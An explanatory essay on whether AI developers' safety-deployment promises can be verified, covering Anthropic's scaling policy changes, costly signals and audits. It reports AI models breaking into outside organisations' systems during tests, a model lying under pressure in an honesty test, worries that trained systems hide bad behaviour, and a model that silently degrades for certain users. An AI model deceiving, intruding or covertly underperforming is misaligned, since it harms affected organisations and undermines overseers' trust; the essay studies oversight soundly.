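# Promises to deploy only safe AI: whether they can be verified, and what they achieve when others can build the same systems

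## The promise and the problem of other developers

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have promised not to deploy a system that they judge too dangerous. Deployment means selling access to a system, publishing it or using it inside the company. The dangers include help with making biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The promises matter most when they come from frontier developers, the companies whose systems are among the most capable of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

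A promise to deploy only safe AI binds only the company that makes it. If that company withholds a dangerous system, another may build and sell a similar one, which would create the same danger. The company also judges for itself whether its system is dangerous, largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

Developers sometimes hold systems back. In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

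### From training to deployment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding useful answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications.

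The developer then builds the model into a system by adding software such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. Deployment is the fifth stage, and monitoring and updating the system in use is the sixth. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In this scheme, the developer makes the deployment decision after building the system and before opening it to users. By then it has paid for the training but earned nothing from the model. It also has its test results, including those on dangerous abilities. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

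In practice the stages overlap, and a developer makes more than one decision. Internal deployment is when a developer uses its own system, often before or without releasing it to the public. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research while customers still use the old one. Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 included separate decisions about release, internal use and training. The company paused general release and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, Scripps News reported. It also delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a decision made before there was any model to deploy, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

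Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about internal deployment, because nobody outside the company uses the system. A promise that covers only public release doesn't restrict internal deployment, and even one that does may leave out testing. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models did this during tests, before Anthropic had put them to any use. KTVU lists the episode alongside several similar ones at other companies.

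The form of a public release also matters. A developer can let people use a model only through its own website or application, or let other companies' software send requests to it. In both cases the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, add safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer can instead release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Open weights let researchers study a model closely, and let people with little money build on work they could not have afforded to do themselves. They also make safeguards easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that once the weights are public, a developer cannot revise its training choices and can trace the spreading versions only to a limited degree.

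### Karnofsky's deployment problem

*Racing through a minefield*, an essay that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published on his blog Cold Takes in December 2022, describes the problem facing a developer that wants to be careful but has competitors. Karnofsky calls this the "deployment problem". A company believes it is about to build an extremely powerful AI system. Deploying it hastily may cause a global disaster, but moving too slowly may only give someone less careful time to deploy a dangerous system. Even if the company builds a system that is both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about other developers.

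Karnofsky's argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that AI could, within this century, automate everything people do to advance science and technology. The second is that such systems might develop aims of their own and overpower humanity unless their developers took special care. The third is that developers would have trouble telling whether a system was dangerous, because training that penalises bad behaviour might teach the system to hide that behaviour until nobody could stop the system.

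He compared the situation to a race through a minefield. Each runner wants to be ahead, but anyone who runs too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine can endanger them all. A runner's own care therefore gives it only limited protection.

Karnofsky sorted the participants, governments as well as companies, into cautious actors, who take the danger very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hoped that at any given time the cautious actors together would have the power to contain the incautious, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He thought it unwise for cautious actors to give up AI development altogether, because the incautious would then probably end up with the more powerful systems. The essay has six kinds of action for a cautious actor:

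- Alignment: do the technical work that makes a system behave as its developers intend.
- Threat assessment: measure how dangerous AI systems are, and demonstrate the danger to others.
- Avoiding races: strike deals with rivals, up to a merger, so that each can take more care.
- Selective information sharing: spread safety methods widely, and keep model weights away from careless developers and thieves.
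- Global monitoring: find dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them, with states in the lead.
- Defensive deployment: deploy a system only when it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but then do so urgently, to help protect against other developers' systems.

Defensive deployment goes further than a promise to deploy only safe AI. The promise forbids a company to release a dangerous system, while Karnofsky also wanted safe systems put to use quickly, for example to find and repair security holes before a dangerous system could exploit them. He left open how safe a system must be. In theory, he wrote, a developer should deploy when the risks of not deploying are greater than the risks of deploying. But the comparison depends on hard-to-assess facts about the developer's own system and everyone else's, and he warned that a company could easily talk itself into believing that its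 systems were the safer ones. The same bias affects the division into cautious and incautious actors, since few companies would call themselves incautious.

Karnofsky did not expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce most of this work. He also argued that even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort to build than a dangerous one, many different groups might try to build powerful systems, and some might not make the extra effort.

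His essay is about AI systems with dangerous aims of their own, but a smaller version of the deployment problem would remain even if such systems never arrived. A model that obeys its users perfectly could still help one of them make a pathogen or break into a power company. If its developer withholds it and a competitor sells a similar model, that user can go to the competitor. The deployment problem arises when there is a serious danger, uncertainty about which systems pose it, and more than one developer able to build them. A cautious developer could simply wait if no one else could build the system. If others could build it but there was no uncertainty about the danger, the developer could at least prove to governments and rivals that the system should not be released.

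### Three separate questions

Karnofsky wrote from the position of a developer that already intends to be careful, but customers, governments and rivals have to ask whether the developer means its promise. A company that intends to keep its word can publish the same policy as one that only wants a good reputation, and the difference may not appear until a test result gives the company a reason to hold back a profitable release. Even then, outsiders may never learn of the result.

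Even a developer with good intentions may not be able to tell that a system is dangerous before it does harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The developers had to decide without knowing whether the models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world.

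How much a developer achieves by holding back a model depends a good deal on how far behind its rivals are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reported. He runs one of the companies he was comparing, so he is well informed but also has an interest in the matter. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on well-known benchmarks. If these estimates are about right, a developer that holds back a model should expect a similar one to appear within months, unless its rivals hold back too.

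Karnofsky has come to think that one company's withdrawal would do little to slow AI development. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many participants do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. He argued that if Anthropic left the race, its competitors would be delighted. Progress would slow a little, he said, mainly because fewer skilled people would be working on it. By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and was married to its president and co-founder, and the interview's introduction acknowledges his large financial stake in the company. His claim is also a judgement about other people's motives, which he did not measure. It is useful mostly because it distinguishes developers who would slow down if their rivals did from those who would not, a distinction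 missing from the minefield comparison.

Evidence on one of these questions may be useless for answering another. An auditor with full access to a company could establish that it ran the tests it had promised and abided by the results, but still not know whether the tests were any good. Even a perfect test would not stop a competitor from deploying a system that failed it.

The directors of Larch, an imaginary company, sincerely promise never to deploy a model that would enable a person without scientific training to make a dangerous pathogen. In March, Larch finishes a new model. Its testers have beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making a pathogen, with and without the model's help. Those with the model do slightly better, but the difference is small enough to be chance, so Larch deploys the model through its own interface. In June, some users connect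 it to software that breaks long procedures into short steps and checks each one. The model then guides beginners through tasks that people in Larch's test could not complete. Larch has deployed a dangerous system despite keeping its promise as well as it knew how.

Larch withdraws the model at once, which it can do because it never published the weights. Many of its customers leave. In October a competitor that has made no such promise publishes the weights of a model with about the same abilities, and the users' software from June works with it after a day's changes. Larch's withdrawal has kept the ability out of reach for four months. That delay would have helped a great deal if, say, the companies that make DNA to order had used it to screen their customers better, but nobody used the time. No company can withdraw the model that people now have on their own computers.

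## What developers promise, and what the promise shows about their intentions

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as Zhipu AI of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not bring a risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own levels, and the text contains no penalty for ignoring them.

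In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. He hoped that people who disagree about the danger could support the same rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help anyone build a weapon can accept it because they expect that the company will never have to act on it.

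### The parts of a safety framework

A framework has to specify which abilities count as dangerous, how the company will test for them, what safeguards it will need if it finds them, who decides, and who may change the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, is one example.

Anthropic's commitments begin with capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses a higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to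 produce something at least as bad as COVID-19. Two more thresholds cover AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage and AI that automates research.

Someone has to turn words such as "significantly" into a measurement. In 2023 Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance. It stopped doing this in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now says it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to publish its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

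The safeguards required at the basic weapons threshold are fairly concrete. Anthropic calls them ASL-3 protections, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. They include classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the weights. At higher thresholds, Anthropic describes an outcome instead of a list of controls. A developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

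Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose.

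The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. Outsiders can therefore see that a rule has changed, but they have no vote. Employees are better placed to object, because at least 200 of them see the full Risk Report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

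### What a promise about deployment leaves open

A promise that covers only deployment allows a company to train any model it likes. The Seoul signatories went further and promised not to develop a system whose risks they could not control. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) likewise describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Covering training matters because a trained model can do damage before anyone decides to release it, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

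Internal use is harder to cover. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report has to include an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose sabotage or automated-research risks well beyond those in earlier reports. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this threshold. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This duty applies to models already in use and does not require Anthropic to delay using them.

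In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, made a related complaint about a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. He objected that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reproduces the list of criticisms in which Calvin made this objection. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

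The gap matters more as AI systems take over AI research, since a company could then gain most of a model's value without selling it. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second condition is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon reach this threshold, though no current model has done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

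Amodei's announcement of November 2026 restricts internal use and development. Besides the 14-day wait and the delayed pre-training, Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the pre-training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

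A developer's promise about deployment does not bind someone who steals the model. The research institute RAND grades the security of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Anthropic (2026) noted, when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, that RAND considers SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state agencies, "currently not possible". Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could help create new kinds of weapon, and promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3.

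In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer has to be able to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees would be able to steal one. That argument is plausible for weapons, but the change also means that a company can meet its own security standard while some of its employees could still steal the model.

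### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards for each. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described the safeguards for AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2 and ASL-3) in detail but left later levels largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more about the models.

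Anthropic wanted its policy to influence other companies' behavior as well as its own. It hoped its rivals would adopt similar policies and governments would turn them into law. It also expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a public event, which would give Anthropic evidence to persuade others to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks in the following months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

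Version 2.0, in October 2024, loosened several rules. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a checkpoint that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought ASL-3 safeguards were necessary at that level. The update tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models that reached the level below.

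In May 2025 Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution, because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic counts this as a success for the policy, which had pushed it to develop better classifiers to comply. That is good evidence that the policy changed the company's behaviour, although the safeguards were affordable and the company could go on selling its models.

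On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later.

Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic split the old requirements into plans it would carry out whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. It kept a duty to delay in some situations that depend on competitors. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls "nonbinding" and grades itself on. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic marked one goal as complete ahead of schedule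 in October 2026, after comparing an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons classifiers with the outside participants in its reward programme.

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4 no longer requires the company to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, and the figure of 200 employees comes from this change. Version 3.4 was still the latest in November 2026, though Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

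### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and the United States federal government had done little about AI safety. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that it would pass easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

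Karnofsky, who defended the change publicly, also argued that the old rules created a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered new safeguards, and possibly a pause if these were not ready, so the people judging an ambiguous test result had a reason to conclude that the model was still below the threshold. The argument has some force, because the thresholds are vague and the company does its own judging. Version 3.0 makes it easier for the company to admit to a danger, but the admission has less effect, because reporting that a model is dangerous does not by itself keep it off the market.

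Critics called the change a broken promise. Calvin's list includes it as a retreat from unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Other critics said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company in advance against later temptation, and that people had chosen careers on that understanding. These critics had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the obligation to pause. Some went further and argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can cancel the commitment whenever it likes.

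Karnofsky replied that he had always regarded the original policy as a first version. Other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and he had expected this one to do the same. In his writing on if-then commitments, he had presented them mainly as a route to regulation and had suggested escape clauses for companies whose rivals did not take part. He accepted that the complaints about broken promises were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also thought that the lack of political will to slow AI down was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause.

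This reply explains what Karnofsky expected, but readers of the policy had only its text and what employees told them. The summary of version 2.2 does not make the commitment depend on other companies. From 2024, a footnote did allow Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But version 3.0 went well beyond that footnote, so the critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise. The suspicion that it did so to release a particular dangerous model has less support. Anthropic says it has not yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing without strong safeguards, and that it changed the rules to prepare for that choice.

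Withdrawing the promise doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Eight months later it filed for a stock-market listing with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic still held back in November 2026 under the new text, although Amodei presented those steps as voluntary. For Anthropic at least, the policy's wording has been a poor guide to what the company would do.

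### Costly signals

Observers who cannot read a company's intentions can look at what it gives up. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a company without that intent would find it too expensive. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea, which scholars of international relations use to study threats and promises between states, to AI. They distinguished four types of signal:

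- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: paying in advance, for example by building facilities for testing.
- Instalment costs: taking on an obligation that the company must keep paying for, such as continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

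A safety framework ties the company's hands, and works as a signal only if breaking it would hurt.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's report includes a case study of language models released in 2022 and 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long system card describing the model's risks and the tests it had run. The report treats the card as a real signal of care, but one overshadowed by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier, after which other companies hurried to bring out competing products. Anthropic had held back its own model, Claude, until a similarly capable product was on the market. The report considers this a costly signal because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she knew the industry well but was not a detached observer.

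How strongly a promise suggests that a company is careful depends on how much more likely careful companies are to make it than careless ones. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Ninety of the careful companies publish a promise to deploy only safe AI, and so do 60 of the careless ones, because publishing is easy and good for business. Of the 150 companies that publish, 90 are careful, so for an observer who knows nothing else about a company, publication raises the probability that it is careful only from 50 to 60 per cent.

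Now suppose that 60 of the careful companies let an outside evaluator work inside the company, but only 10 of the careless ones do, because the rest fear what the evaluator would find. Of the 70 that accept, 60 are careful, so acceptance raises the probability that a company is careful to about 86 per cent. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, gives the same result. The prior odds are 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, for the promise and 60/10, or 6, for accepting the evaluator.

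These figures are invented, but they show that silence can be more informative than a promise. Only 50 companies publish nothing, and 10 of them are careful, so failing to publish lowers the probability that a company is careful from 50 to 20 per cent. Refusing an evaluator lowers it less, to about 31 per cent, because 40 careful companies also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If a law then requires every company to publish a framework, publication no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, and the probability returns to 50 per cent. The published frameworks could still help hold companies to account.

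A costly act is a good signal that a company is careful when it would cost a careless company more, or when only a careful company would think it worth the cost. High cost alone isn't enough, because a careless company with plenty of money could fund a large safety laboratory as advertising.

In an October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz published in full, Amodei listed choices that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic business. He said the company blocks biological questions so strictly that it loses legitimate scientific customers, while competitors advertise their more permissive models. He said it had also withheld its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. His other examples were Anthropic's support for California's AI law and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

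The biological filters are probably the most convincing item. They lose the company customers as long as they are in place, which makes them an instalment cost, and outsiders can check how strict they are by using the product. Refusing Chinese customers is also expensive, but it may reveal more about the company's view of China than about how it treats its own dangerous models. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had cost Anthropic a great deal, but suspected that other considerations had forced it to make several of them.

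Calvin's list also has items that point the other way, including agreements to buy $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business. They are weak evidence about whether Anthropic is a careful company because of its strategy, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under this strategy, a responsible company shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks the strategy works best for a company at the front of the field, so a careful company following it would buy as much computing power as a careless one that only wanted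 to win.

### Trusts and public-benefit status

A company can also signal its intentions through its legal structure, which is harder to change than a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this lowered the value of their shares in the near term.

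Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to be careful, but does little to compel those who don't. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain how the status differs from that of an ordinary company. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. It is unclear how heavily they must weigh them, and a public benefit is much harder to measure than a profit. A spectacles retailer and an insurance company have the same status, so adopting it is not very expensive. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit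 becomes costly.

Anthropic's trust goes further than public-benefit status. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the directors, though they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. An ordinary shareholder who wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner would have little power to force it. A company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to ask investors for such a substantial concession.

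But founders may also want such a structure simply to keep control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company filed in October, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety. If he is right, the structure protects the founders' judgement from investors but does less to protect outsiders from the founders.

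Formal powers can also fail when they are used. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not keep the company together without its staff and investors. A trust with the power to replace directors could face the same difficulty.

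Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced the delays of November 2026 on its own. Companies avoid promising investors too much in a prospectus, which may be why this one suggested less restraint than Anthropic then showed.

### The compliance record

A company's record of keeping earlier promises is more direct evidence of its intentions than what it has given up, but outsiders can check only part of that record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. Companies had made these commitments to the United States government since 2023, and they included testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights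 from theft.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was slightly over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have had good security and published nothing about it. Nobody checked whether the disclosures were accurate, so high scores may be misleading too. The White House commitments also contained no promise to withhold a dangerous model, so the study provides little evidence about whether a company would keep such a promise.

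In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Unless a company sets such limits, nobody can show that it has exceeded them. The grades apply only to the documents, however, and a company with a poor document may be careful in practice.

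Some companies have admitted breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk at most. It responded to the late evaluations partly by allowing more time between rounds, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the lapses, but its response shows that a company that writes its own rules can react to a breach by relaxing them.

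xAI is unusual in having published both a numerical limit and a result above it. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 used an honesty test called MASK to measure the risk that people might lose control of an AI system. The test establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then pressures it to say something else and counts how often it lies. xAI's condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent. Later that month it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with a model card that gave a rate of about 72 per cent.

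Critics said that xAI had broken its framework within days of publishing it. In the model card, xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concern because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It may have been right about the risk, since a model that lies under pressure in conversation is not necessarily dangerous as a programming tool. But the framework's condition had no exception for programming tools, and xAI explained the difference only when it released the model, although a threshold is supposed to settle such questions before a company has a product it wants to sell.

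The critics could make their case only because xAI had published both a numerical limit and the model's test result. A company with a vaguer limit, or one that kept its test results private, could have released the same model without any visible breach. The public record of broken promises therefore probably overrepresents companies that make precise promises and report their results.

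## What independent checks can establish

Inspectors can check records of what a company did, but not its intentions. If Larch, the imaginary company that promised not to deploy a dangerous model, ran its tests, its computers should hold the results.

A developer releasing a model might claim that "the model we deployed passed this test and runs with these safeguards". This is only as reassuring as it sounds if the developer ran the test, reported all the results, and is giving users the model it tested, with the safeguards switched on. Most readers would also assume that the developer is not using a riskier version internally, although that is not part of the claim.

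If an outsider is 90 per cent sure of each of these five points, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the outsider should be only 59 per cent sure that all five are true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice the doubts are related, because a company that misleads the public on one point is more likely to do so on the others, so the right figure is between 59 and 90 per cent.

### The parts of a safety claim

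A developer can identify the model it tested by publishing a hash of the weights. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. An outsider has to watch the developer calculate the hash, or trust the equipment that calculates it, because otherwise the developer could publish the hash of a different file. Even a genuine hash covers only the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers also cannot verify a model's numerical precision, the hidden instructions that a provider adds to their requests, or how much reasoning the provider allows before the model answers. Changing these conditions could change whether the same weights pass a test.

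To check that a company has reported every result, an auditor needs its internal logs and, ideally, a list of planned tests from before the testing began. Without them, a company can repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the company runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best result, there is a 64 per cent chance that it can report a pass. An auditor who compares the logs with records of chip use may find runs missing from the logs, unless the company ran them on computers the auditor doesn't know about.

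A company can also mislead by leaving things out. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public version omitted that doubt, which matters because progress at double the earlier rate is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Readers learned of it because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid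 slowdown calls, research group says*.

Users may get a different model from the tested one for ordinary commercial reasons, such as when a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. Developers can also deliberately change a model's behaviour in certain situations. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Fable model's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. An evaluator who asked only ordinary questions would never have seen the weaker version. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* cites the case in arguing that developers should guarantee how a model behaves in use, as well as what they trained it to do. Outsiders can look for such differences by comparing answers from ordinary accounts with those from the test, or ask the provider for technical proof of which model answered.

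Anyone can test safeguards by signing up as an ordinary customer and trying to get help that the system is supposed to refuse, but this shows only how the system treats that account on that day. A developer may exempt trusted customers, as Anthropic does, or run weaker filters when another company resells the model. To check for these differences, an auditor needs the current settings, the list of exemptions and a record of changes. Even then, a user may later find a way around the safeguards.

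The hardest claim to verify is that a company is not using a riskier model internally, because the auditor has to show that something doesn't exist. Testing released models would not show which unreleased ones exist or how much they help employees, so the auditor needs an inventory of models, records of chip use and the freedom to question staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR presumably had to rely on each company to say which model was its most capable. Later that year, METR reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal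 polls and interviews, employees using the most capable of the three estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

### Audits and levels of assurance

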